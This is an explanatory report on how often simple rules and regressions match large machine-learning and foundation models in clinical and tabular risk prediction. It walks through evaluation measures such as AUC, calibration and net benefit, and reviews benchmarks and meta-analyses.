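# How often simple rules match large models on consequential prediction tasks

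## What counts as a simple rule, a large model and a match?

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a person and estimates how likely some outcome is, such as a heart attack or a loan default. Doctors, lenders, judges and public agencies use these estimates to decide whom to treat, lend to or release. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) note in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising health prediction models, that researchers publish thousands of these models a year, and that 381 models for the prognosis of covid-19 appeared in the first 15 months of the pandemic.

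People have drawn up points scores by hand since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess made one to predict who would break parole (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A lender can now instead add up the outputs of a thousand decision trees or use a neural network with billions of parameters. Researchers can measure whether the larger model predicts better, and by enough to matter, but their published results are hard to compare, partly because they mean different things by "simple", "machine learning" and "as good as".

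### Four classes of model

Short rules are models that a person can apply by hand, either a few if-then statements or a points score with a few items. Logistic regression and its relatives form the next group. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

An invented patient shows the difference. She is 80, has had two emergency admissions in the past year, has a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per decilitre, and is about to go home. The hospital wants to know whether she will be back within 30 days. A three-item score gives one point for being 75 or older, one for any emergency admission in the past year and one for haemoglobin below 10. She has two points, and the hospital phones everyone with two or more. A logistic regression on the same three facts might look like this:

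z = −3.0 + 0.04 × (age − 65) + 0.5 × (emergency admissions) + 0.2 × (12 − haemoglobin)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For her, z = −3.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = −1.2, and the probability is 0.23. A patient of 76 with one admission and the same haemoglobin also has two points, but the regression puts that patient's risk at 0.13. Although the points score doesn't capture this difference, a nurse can calculate the score at the bedside.

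An additive model replaces each straight-line term in a regression with a curve, so that risk can rise slowly up to age 70 and steeply after it. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern version. This report groups additive models with regressions because anyone can still plot and read each curve separately.

Gradient-boosted trees are harder to read. They sum hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One tree might raise the predicted risk only for patients over 75 whose haemoglobin is below 9, so the effect of one fact can depend on another even if no analyst thought of it. Random forests, which average many trees, belong in the same class, as do neural networks trained from scratch for a single task.

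The last class is the large pretrained model. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, and it makes predictions on a new table without retraining. A large language model (LLM) is pretrained on text, and an analyst can ask it for a prediction or use it to turn written records into numbers.

Most published ties are between regressions and decision trees, random forests or purpose-trained neural networks. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) gathered 71 clinical studies for *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* and found no average difference in ranking ability across the 145 comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias. The machine-learning methods were mostly single classification trees (30 studies), random forests (28), neural networks (26) and support vector machines (24), an older method that draws a boundary between two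 groups. Of the 26 neural-network studies, 22 used networks with one hidden layer, which are tiny by present standards. All 71 studies date from January 2016 to August 2017, before LLMs of today's kind existed, so a tie in them is no evidence about a frontier system.

The tie between regression and machine learning doesn't carry over to short rules either. Single trees, the closest thing in the review to a list of if-then statements, did worse than the other machine-learning methods. This may be partly because of how people grow trees, since Rudin points out that the usual procedures can use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. But points scores can also do worse than machine learning. In *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (2024), a study of emergency admissions at one site, every machine-learning model produced fewer daily alerts than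 the early warning score, except at the highest sensitivities. The tie therefore doesn't show that a checklist is as good as a frontier model, since regression isn't a checklist and the machine-learning methods it tied with weren't frontier models.

Researchers disagree about where penalised logistic regression belongs in this scheme. It is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks them towards zero and, in the version called the lasso, drops some inputs altogether. Analysts usually set the size of the penalty by trying several values on held-back data. Christodoulou and colleagues count the method as logistic regression. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, say that they adopt the same definition, but in their table they classify a regression as machine learning if analysts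 used the data to set its penalty or choose its inputs. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for depression in patients with diabetes* (2026) likewise includes regressions that used the lasso to pick inputs and excludes "pure traditional" ones. Moons and colleagues call any strict division between statistics and machine learning a "false dichotomy".

This report counts penalised logistic regression as logistic regression, because the finished model is a weighted sum that fits on a page, however the analyst arrived at the weights. This affects the tally, because Hu's table counts a penalised regression beating a plain one as a win for machine learning and this report does not.

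### Complicated is not the same as secret

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box: a function too complicated for any human to understand, and a function whose owner will not disclose it. This report calls both "opaque", but in practice a model can be one kind without being the other.

Epic Systems, the American health-records company, has sold both a simple and a complicated version of its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted after its release in 2018, was a proprietary penalised logistic regression, which is mathematically simple. The 2022 revision is also proprietary but uses gradient-boosted trees, which are more complicated. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters,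 and the newer one did better at all four health systems. The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that trees predict better than regression, because Epic had also fixed known design problems and each site had tuned the new model to its own past patients, while nobody had rebuilt the regression with the same care.

Models that are complicated but not secret are also common, such as boosted trees with public code. Outsiders can see which inputs such a model uses and run test cases on it, whereas they may be unable to run even one on a secret formula. Disclosure would end secrecy, but it would do little to make a model with a thousand trees easier to understand. Rudin adds that sellers have a reason to make their models complicated, because a very short secret formula is easy to reverse-engineer. When a short rule predicts as well as a proprietary score, as happened with COMPAS, a risk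 score used in American courts, the proprietary score may itself be simple.

### Ranking, calibration and net benefit

The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which 64 of the 71 studies in the Christodoulou review reported. If each person who had the outcome is paired with each person who did not, AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who had it. A tied pair counts as half. Suppose a model scored seven people. The three who went on to have the outcome had predicted risks of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30, and the four who did not had risks of 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The person at 0.80 ranks above all four of the others, the one at 0.45 above three, and the one at 0.30 above two, so nine of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered and the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect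 ranking gives 1.

Because AUC cannot exceed 1, a gain of 0.05 is a bigger improvement near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 0.70 to 0.75 removes a sixth of the wrongly ordered pairs, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 removes half. Reviewers who average over many studies therefore often use logit(AUC), the natural logarithm of AUC / (1 − AUC). On that scale, the first gain is 0.25 and the second is 0.75. The scale also makes some results look more precise than they are. The average difference of 0.00 in the review had a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If a regression has an AUC of 0.75, that interval puts the AUC of a typical competing model anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78.

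AUC depends only on how the risks are ordered. Dividing all seven risks by ten leaves it at 0.75, though the person at 0.80 now has a stated risk of 8%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) do the same to a prostate cancer model in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. The division destroys calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among people given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the event. The crudest check of calibration compares the sum of the predicted risks with the number of events. The seven original risks add up to 2.7, which is close to the three actual events.

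Some models rank cases well but are poorly calibrated. For example, ADNEX estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested it on 894 women and found an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

Neither measure includes what a mistake costs. Net benefit does. It starts from the threshold t, the lowest risk at which someone would act, and uses it to set an exchange rate between true and false alarms:

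net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A surgeon who would choose the more extensive operation at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, so a false positive does a ninth as much harm as a true positive does good. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the extensive operation. The model spared 296 women with benign tumours that operation but missed 20 cancers. At nine to one, sparing those 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers, so the net gain is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers among 894 women. That gain is worthwhile, but smaller than an AUC of 0.91 might suggest. Van Calster and colleagues state that no value of AUC makes a model "useful".

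### When two models match

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will have a bad event. Staff can respond to only 100 alerts, so they rank the patients by predicted risk and select the top 100, first with a simple model and then with a large one.

| | Alert nobody | Simple model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 0 | 30 | 33 |
| False alarms | 0 | 70 | 67 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
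| Net benefit, t = 10% | 0 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is useless here because flagging no one scores highest. Calibration doesn't matter either, because staff take the top 100 patients whatever their predicted risks. AUC is only loosely relevant because it also counts pairs of patients too far down the list to trigger an alert. Such capacity limits are common. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, give the example of an intensive care unit with three free beds, and call the value a model retains under such a limit "realized net benefit".

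Whether 30 against 33 counts as a match depends on what the alerts are for. Suppose they predict cardiac arrests, each one brings a team that can sometimes prevent the arrest, and the large model runs on data the hospital already holds. With 50,000 patients a year, the large model would catch 150 more arrests in time for the team to try to prevent them, and few doctors would call that a match. Suppose instead that the alerts predict missed appointments and prompt reminder calls, and that the large model requires a licence fee and a technician. A clinic could reasonably have decided beforehand not to pay for fewer than five extra catches per 1,000 patients, in which case the two models match for its purposes.

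In the rest of this report, two models therefore match when their difference falls within a margin, stated in advance, that would not change the decisions made. No single AUC figure can serve as that margin for every task. Vickers and colleagues hold that any gain in net benefit is worth taking in theory, but that in practice one weighs it against the effort of collecting the data and running the model. The test tradeoff, which is one divided by the difference in net benefit, is a convenient way to do this. In the invented hospital it is 300, so staff must run the large model on 300 patients for each extra event caught, net of false alarms.

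A gap between two models can also be due to chance. Suppose both models catch the same 25 events, the simple one catches five more that the large one misses, and the large one catches eight that the simple one misses. The large model's lead of three then has a 95% interval of about −4 to +10. Because that interval includes zero and extends past the clinic's margin of five, these data establish neither a win nor a match, and the lack of a significant difference is a poor reason to call the result a tie. Vickers and colleagues would say that someone who must pick a model today should take the one with the higher expected benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. They are right about that choice, but a claim of equivalence needs more data.

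Moving to a different hospital can affect results more than switching models. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care under a similar limit, with alerts for 10% of patients. It flagged 52% of the patients who died in one database and 34% in another. That gap of 18 percentage points is six times the gap in the invented example.

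A urine test for prostate cancer shows how people can disagree about how small a gap counts as a match. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts the test from 18 genes to seven. Both versions are penalised regressions, so the comparison is between a long and a short list of inputs. On outside patients, the AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.784. With each test set to catch 95% of high-grade cancers, the 18-gene test would have spared 219 of 592 men without such cancer a biopsy, and the seven-gene test 188. The test tradeoff was 122, meaning that a clinic would need to run at least 122 of the 18-gene tests for each additional true positive. Tang and colleagues judged that not worthwhile, and noted that reasonable differences in data cleaning moved the AUC by one or two points. The drop was slightly larger, at 2.3 points, and the 31 additional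 men who would have had an unnecessary biopsy might set a different margin. When the researchers added prostate volume to both versions, the 18-gene test spared 240 men and the seven-gene test 241.

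## How often do simple models match on broad collections of tabular data?

In 1993 the computer scientist Robert Holte tested rules that predict an outcome from a single column of a table. For each column, a program split the values into a few ranges, predicted the most common outcome in each range and counted its mistakes. It then kept the column with the fewest mistakes. Holte reported, in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, that on most of 16 datasets the best one-column rule was as accurate as the rules that most learning programs of the time produced. Both simple and complex models have improved greatly since then.

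Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022) call the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one the "cost of comprehensibility". They compared the two kinds of model on 90 classification datasets and found that the readable models were less accurate on 69% of them. The loss was usually small, but on a few datasets it was very large. Because the 69% includes datasets where the loss was tiny, it doesn't show how often the opaque model is worth using.

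Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of additive models with standard machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call this strong evidence against the trade-off. But 20 datasets is a small sample, and a different 20 could give a different answer.

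The choice of datasets is a significant problem because collections often contain the same table twice, or tables for which nobody would need a prediction. For *TabArena* (2025), Erickson, Purucker and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. One of those benchmarks was *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2023), and only 13 of its 196 datasets met the new criteria. That paper found that the difference between neural networks and boosted trees was often negligible. Both kinds of model are opaque, so even on good datasets a tie between them is no evidence that regression would match them.

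### Which simple model to use

Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of readable models so far, covering 16 methods and 216 datasets. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the outcome is a number, and seven on 79 datasets where it is yes or no. They included no opaque models, so their results can help with choosing a simple baseline but can't show whether it is good enough to use instead of an opaque model.

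When the outcome was a number, the order was clear. The EBM, an additive model, came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear regression was near the bottom. When the outcome was yes or no, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, which treats every input as independent, was well behind. The other models' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them. These models included logistic regression, decision trees at most six questions deep, and trees that a slower algorithm had made as small as it could. The small trees are the closest models in the study to short rules.

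Two models can have similar average ranks even when each beats the other by a wide margin half the time, so a small tree and a regression may still perform very differently on a given table. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which model would win from 11 properties of the data, such as the number of rows and how much the two classes overlap. This worked for numerical outcomes but failed almost completely for yes-or-no ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic regression alone may therefore understate what a simple model can do, and it's better to try several kinds of simple model on the data at hand.

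They also tested the models on data that differed from the training data. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For numerical outcomes, they left out a quarter of the range during training and tested on that quarter. In the numerical tests, the EBM and symbolic regression stayed near the top, single trees fell in the ranking, and the lasso, a penalised regression, held up better than most. The yes-or-no results still showed no clear pattern. Artificially shifting the outcome is a narrower test than moving a model to a new hospital, where patients, equipment and record-keeping may all change together.

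### How a tabular foundation model works

Regressions and boosted-tree models learn from the table they will be used on, whereas tabular foundation models are trained beforehand, many of them entirely on synthetic tables. TabPFN was the first to show that this could work. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) describes the process for a more recent model.

A program randomly chooses a table's size and a diagram of causes and effects. It sends random values through the diagram and computes each variable from its causes with a randomly chosen function. Some variables become the table's columns, one becomes the outcome, and others stay hidden, as many causes do in real life. The program discards any table whose columns carry no usable information about the outcome.

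The neural network then receives a made-up table with the outcomes filled in for some rows and predicts the missing outcomes. After each batch of 64 tables, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to improve the predictions. TabAbax trained on 550,000 such batches. Because no two tables are about the same thing, the network learns a general way to predict missing outcomes from the filled-in rows.

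Suppose a hospital wants to use the finished model to predict whether the 80-year-old patient described earlier will be readmitted within 30 days. It gives the network her row, together with the rows of several thousand past patients whose outcomes are known. The network compares the values within each column, for example to determine whether a haemoglobin level of 11 is unusual at this hospital. It then relates the facts within each row, such as age and previous admissions. TabAbax does both steps twice and then condenses each patient's row into a fixed-length list of numbers. Finally, it compares her list with those of the past patients and estimates her probability of readmission, giving more weight to the outcomes of patients who resemble her in relevant ways.

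The weights stay the same, so the hospital doesn't train anything. It can swap in a different table the next day and predict something else. But the model has about 29 million weights, compared with four in the readmission regression, and nobody can follow how the model combines them.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the network may be trained on too few noisy tables, because the program discards made-up tables with too little signal. Many real tables are noisy, including many of those used to predict what people will do.

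### The standings in October 2026

Two public leaderboards compare these models with regression. TabArena uses 51 tables selected by Erickson and colleagues, with 500 to 250,000 training rows each. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, which has 142 tables chosen from 1,128 candidates, with up to a million rows each. BeyondArena also includes harder tests, in which a model must predict later cases from earlier ones or work on groups that were absent from training, such as a new hospital. Some tables appear in both collections, so adding the two counts would overstate the total.

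Cheng and colleagues published both leaderboards as they stood in October 2026. The first three models below are tabular foundation models, and LightGBM is a popular version of gradient-boosted trees. "Tuned" means the benchmark's organisers tried many settings, and "ensembled" means they averaged the predictions from several good ones. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Model | TabArena: average rank of 99 | TabArena: improvability | BeyondArena: average rank of 41 | BeyondArena: improvability |
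|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 6.2 | 4.4% | 7.8 | 7.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 9.2 | 7.6% | 9.5 | 11.0% |
| TabFM | 12.3 | 6.6% | 13.7 | 10.8% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 38.7 | 17.1% | 19.7 | 17.4% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 55.0 | 20.6% | no entry | no entry |
| Random forest, default settings | 79.2 | 28.0% | 32.3 | 26.1% |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned and ensembled | 80.1 | 33.8% | 31.0 | 29.0% |

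Regression does badly on broad collections of tabular data. Its best version ranks 94th of 99 entries on TabArena and 37th of 41 on BeyondArena, although many entries are the same method with different amounts of tuning. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranks in the middle on TabArena, and BeyondArena had no EBM entry.

Foundation models took the lead only recently. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* tested three earlier ones against boosted trees, purpose-trained neural networks and regression. At least one of the three was significantly better than all the older methods on half of the tables, and the best of the three tied with the best older method on another fifth. They tended to fall behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on groups absent from the training data, as when a hospital buys a model built elsewhere. Newer foundation models had taken the overall lead by October. Some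 of the people who run the two leaderboards also build competing models, which is one of several reasons to treat small differences near the top with caution.

### From ranks to gaps

Both leaderboards order their entries by Elo, a rating system from chess. On every table, each pair of models plays a game, and the one with the lower error wins. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, so a model that leads another by d points should beat it on this share of tables:

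expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On BeyondArena, LightGBM has an Elo score of 1,150 and regression has 908, so LightGBM should win on about 80% of tables. Kumo-Tabular, with 1,429, should beat regression on about 95%. On TabArena, LightGBM leads the EBM by 156 points and should win on 71%. (The two scales have different starting points, so scores can't be compared between them.) Elo counts a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.1, so it measures only how often one model beats another, and the scores would be the same even if every win were too small to matter.

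Average rank has the same defect. On BeyondArena, a tuned regression and a random forest with default settings both have an average rank of 32.3, but the regression falls short of the best model by 30.1% on average and the random forest by 26.1%. The problem is worst when many models have nearly the same score. One TabArena task is to predict which of a bank's customers will accept a telephone offer. Seven models beat the EBM on this task, but all by 0.003 of AUC or less, a difference the bank would not notice.

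Improvability is the measure of size. For each table, it is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the error of the model in question:

improvability = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error

The leaderboards average this over all the tables. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is 1 − AUC, the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. If a regression has an AUC of 0.80, its error is 0.20. Cutting that by 29%, regression's average on BeyondArena, leaves 0.142, so the AUC rises to about 0.86. The leaderboards measure error differently for numerical outcomes and those with more than two categories, so this conversion is only a rough guide to the average.

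The jump from 0.80 to 0.86 also overstates the gain from switching, because the "best model" is whichever of the 41 entries did best on that table, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. Even Kumo-Tabular falls short of the best model by 7.8% on average. If the gaps were the same on every table, replacing regression with Kumo-Tabular would remove 23% of the error and raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.85, while replacing it with LightGBM would remove 14% and raise the AUC to 0.83.

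Gains of three to five points of AUC are too large to call a match in most of the uses that matter here. They are larger than the loss from shortening the prostate cancer test, which was already a debatable match. The EBM is much closer to the boosted trees. On the same assumption of equal gaps, LightGBM would remove about 4% of the EBM's error, a gain of less than one point if the EBM's AUC is 0.80. Ensembling makes an EBM harder to read because it averages several models, but it makes little difference to performance. Without it, the EBM's improvability on TabArena is 21.2% instead of 20.6%.

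### Where the average gap comes from

The gaps vary from table to table. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues published each table's scores for the models available then. The nine tasks below are all the yes-or-no tasks in one stretch of their alphabetical list, so the selection doesn't depend on the results. The first three columns of numbers are AUCs. Regression and the EBM are tuned and ensembled, and the "best" column shows the highest score of any single type of model.

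| Task: predict whether... | Logistic regression | EBM | Best | Improvability of regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a blood donor will give again | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.4% |
| a bank customer will accept a telephone offer | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 7% |
| a German borrower is a bad risk | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 7% |
| a customer will buy an insurance policy | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 14% |
| a customer will respond to a marketing campaign | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.919 | 15% |
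| a credit card holder will default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 17% |
| an Android app is malware | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 32% |
| a customer will leave | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 | 63% |
| an airline passenger is satisfied | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 86% |

Regression's average improvability on these nine is 27%, close to its averages on the full leaderboards. Two tasks, the departing customers and the airline passengers, account for more than 60% of the total. Without them the average is 13%. So in this sample the average gap comes largely from a minority of tables, which fits what Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou found on their 90. The gap is even larger on one of the BeyondArena tables, which covers defaults among home-equity borrowers. Regression has an AUC of 0.80 there, and a tuned neural network has 0.99.

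Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a small difference in AUC becomes a large percentage when little error is left. Regression trails the best model by only 0.006 on the malware task, which counts as 32%, and by 0.043 on credit card defaults, which counts as 17%. A phone company that scans millions of apps might care a great deal about a gain of 0.006, but most lenders would prefer a gain of 0.043.

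The number of near-ties among the nine tasks depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.01 AUC, regression ties with the best model on two tasks and the EBM does so on six. With a margin of 0.02, regression ties on five and the EBM on all nine. Both margins are reasonable, since data cleaning alone changed the AUC on the prostate test by about as much. Nine tasks are too few to estimate the share of near-ties precisely. At the 0.01 margin, the share on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 35% to 88% for the EBM and from about 6% to 55% for regression.

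The middle columns show why regression sometimes loses badly. The EBM closes 93% of the gap between regression and the best model on departing customers, and 91% on credit card defaults. Most of what regression misses on these tasks is therefore simple enough for an EBM to capture, such as a risk that rises and then levels off, or a pair of inputs that matter together. A careful analyst would look for such patterns and add them to a regression by hand. Erickson and colleagues didn't do this for any model, and they warn that it could change the rankings. Their results are a fair test of regression without these additions, but a hospital or lender building its own model would normally put in more work.

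BeyondArena has signs of the same unevenness. On its 98 tables with categories as outcomes, including yes-or-no ones, the best version of regression has an average rank of 29.4, and the best random forest has 28.9. The harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives much more weight to high finishes, is 16.6 for regression and 22.0 for the random forest. Regression is sometimes close to the top and sometimes far behind, while the forest is mediocre nearly everywhere.

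Large gaps are more common when the outcome is a number. On the 44 BeyondArena tables with numeric outcomes, regression's improvability is 24.5% and LightGBM's is 7.9%. Several of these tasks come from physics or engineering. In TabArena's table on the sound a wing section makes in an air stream, regression's typical error is more than four times the best model's, and the EBM's is 80% higher than the best. For the strength of concrete, regression's error is about twice the best and the EBM's is 6% higher. Laboratory measurements like these contain little noise, so a flexible model can find a lot of real structure. Human behavior is noisier, which tends to narrow the gaps between models. Averages over mixed collections therefore probably understate how well simple models predict loan defaults or readmissions.

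Newer models may have broken some of these ties. When TabArena opened in 2025, the best model on each table had on average 8.3% less error than LightGBM. By October 2026 the figure was 17.1% on the same 51 tables. The best available error had fallen by roughly a tenth, partly because there were more entries to choose from. If the error fell evenly across tables, the best AUC on credit card defaults would have risen from 0.788 to about 0.81, and the EBM's 0.784 would no longer be a near-tie. If it fell mostly on tables like the airline one, where the remaining error was already tiny, nearly all the ties would still stand. The leaderboard averages are consistent with either.

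## How often do simple models match in clinical risk prediction?

On structured medical records, regression usually scores within a few AUC points of much larger models. Short rules are less consistent, with some matching machine learning and others performing much worse.

The best-known evidence is the 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no average difference in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias. A comparison is biased if its design favours one side, for example because the machine-learning model gets more inputs than the regression. The review also contained 137 comparisons at high risk of bias. In these, machine learning led by 0.34 on the logit(AUC) scale, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.47. If the regression has an AUC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 puts the other model at 0.81:

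logit(0.75) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

1.10 + 0.34 = 1.44

AUC = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.44)) = 0.81

A gain of six points would change many decisions, but it appears only in the comparisons with doubtful methods. A simple average of all 282 comparisons would obscure this by showing a gain of about three points for machine learning. Bias is the most obvious explanation for the gap between the two groups of comparisons, but the review doesn't prove it, because the groups may also differ in other ways, such as the diseases they cover.

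The datasets were also small. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 inputs and eight events (patients with the outcome) per input. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per input as a regression to perform stably. In many of the 71 studies, machine learning therefore had little chance of outperforming regression. Regressions often have too little data as well. In a 2023 review that Hu and colleagues cite, 73% of logistic regression models fell below the recommended minimum sample size.

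### Reviews since 2019

Later reviews of single conditions also mostly found no significant difference. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies and found an average AUC of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for the best machine-learning model in each study. The difference in logit(AUC) was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, this difference puts machine learning at about 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.81. That range includes both no difference and a gain as large as the one in Christodoulou's biased comparisons.

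Results are similar for cancer survival, where the usual simple model is Cox regression, a relative of logistic regression that predicts the time until an event. In *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction*, Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025) found 21 studies that compared Cox regression with machine learning and could pool seven of them. Across those seven, the standardised difference in ranking ability was 0.01 (interval −0.01 to 0.03).

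In *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, Zhang, Daniel and colleagues reviewed 90 studies published up to January 2026. They compared the best machine-learning models with the best regressions and found no significant difference for preterm birth (p = 0.07) or for babies who are small for their gestational age (p = 0.31). Machine learning had a significantly higher AUC for stillbirth (p = 0.03), but this is weak evidence of a real advantage. If there were no true difference for any of the three outcomes, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 9% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The preterm result is also too close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 to count as evidence that the models match.

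Three-quarters of the obesity studies and almost all the perinatal ones were at high risk of bias. In the 2019 review, comparisons at high risk of bias favoured machine learning, and picking the best of several machine-learning models favours it too. If the same is true of the obesity and perinatal studies, the true gaps are probably smaller than the published ones. The reviews provide much less evidence on whether the predicted risks were accurate. None of the obesity studies assessed calibration, and neither did 79% of the studies in the 2019 review.

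### When there are millions of patients

If regression matched more complex models only because the datasets were small, it should fall behind on very large ones. A benchmark posted in September 2026 is the best test of this so far. As Yesil (2026) reports in *Simple models match complex AI in surgery risk*, the researchers trained several models on 4,995,670 operations from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on 963,565 from 2024. Every model received the same 69 facts known before the operation and predicted four outcomes over the following 30 days.

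A transformer (the type of neural network behind LLMs) adapted to tables had the highest AUC, ranging from 0.755 to 0.955 across the four outcomes. Logistic regression's AUC was 0.010 to 0.030 lower. A simpler neural network was statistically indistinguishable from the transformer, and classifiers that used an LLM to turn the records into numbers did no better than the models built for tables.

With nearly a million test cases, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. It could also matter near the top of the scale, where raising the AUC by 0.010, from 0.945 to 0.955, removes 18% of the wrongly ordered pairs. Yesil's conclusion that a hospital has no financial or operational justification for using the transformer is therefore too strong. A hospital that already collects the 69 facts could run either model cheaply, and one that uses the predictions to allocate scarce intensive-care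 beds might want the extra one to three points. But the benchmark is strong evidence against the idea that regression ties only for lack of data, because the large model had only a small advantage even after training on five million cases.

Simple and large models had even more similar results for hip fractures. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) followed 3.5 million people in Sweden aged 50 or over, of whom 142,327 broke a hip. The researchers started with 139,980 variables from national records on diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and social circumstances. A neural network using 2,500 of these variables had an AUC of 0.88 for fractures within two years, and a version using 35 had an AUC of 0.87. Cox regressions with 35 and 400 variables had similar AUCs, and both kinds of model were well calibrated. Nobody has yet tested the models outside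 Sweden.

### Short rules are less reliable

In the same Swedish study, a regression matched the neural network, but a one-item rule did much worse. The rule, which is Sweden's recommended approach to prevention, picks out people who have recently had a fracture. It had an AUC of 0.55 for predicting hip fracture within two years. It flagged 12% of the people who went on to break a hip, compared with 84% for the neural network. The network also flagged 21% of the people who did not break a hip, while the rule flagged 2%. A health service that can treat only a few people might accept the rule's misses, but it would do better to use the regression with a higher threshold.

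A short rule can also match every model it is compared with. LACE is a points score that predicts hospital readmission from the length of stay, whether the admission was an emergency, the patient's other illnesses and recent emergency department visits. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, Sharma, Thompson and colleagues (2025) compared LACE with models that used up to 32 variables. Their data covered 5,371 admissions to an Australian hospital, of which 1,024 were followed by a readmission within 30 days.

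| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lasso (penalised logistic regression) | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 |
| LACE, a four-item points score | 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.60 |
| Neural network | 0.60 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.55 |

The differences among the top five were not significant. Boosted trees were significantly worse than regression, and their predicted risks were far from the observed rates until the researchers corrected them. LACE compares well mainly because the other models also predicted poorly. At an AUC of 0.61, it misorders nearly four in ten pairs of patients with different outcomes. The hospital would lose almost no accuracy by choosing this four-item score over the others, but it might reasonably conclude that none of the six is accurate enough to use in choosing who gets extra help at home.

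### Early warning scores

Early warning scores probably offer the best comparison between short rules and opaque models, because hospitals use both every day for the same purpose. Between 4% and 5% of patients on ordinary wards deteriorate badly enough to die there or need intensive care, and staff who notice early can sometimes prevent it.

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a short British rule. A nurse gives each of six vital signs zero to three points, depending on how far it is from normal, and adds two points if the patient is receiving oxygen. For example, a patient who is alert and breathing ordinary air would score two points for a breathing rate of 22 and one point each for an oxygen saturation of 95%, a temperature of 38.5°C, a systolic blood pressure of 105 and a pulse of 95. None of these readings is alarming alone, but the total is six. A score of five usually prompts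 an urgent review, and a score of seven an emergency response.

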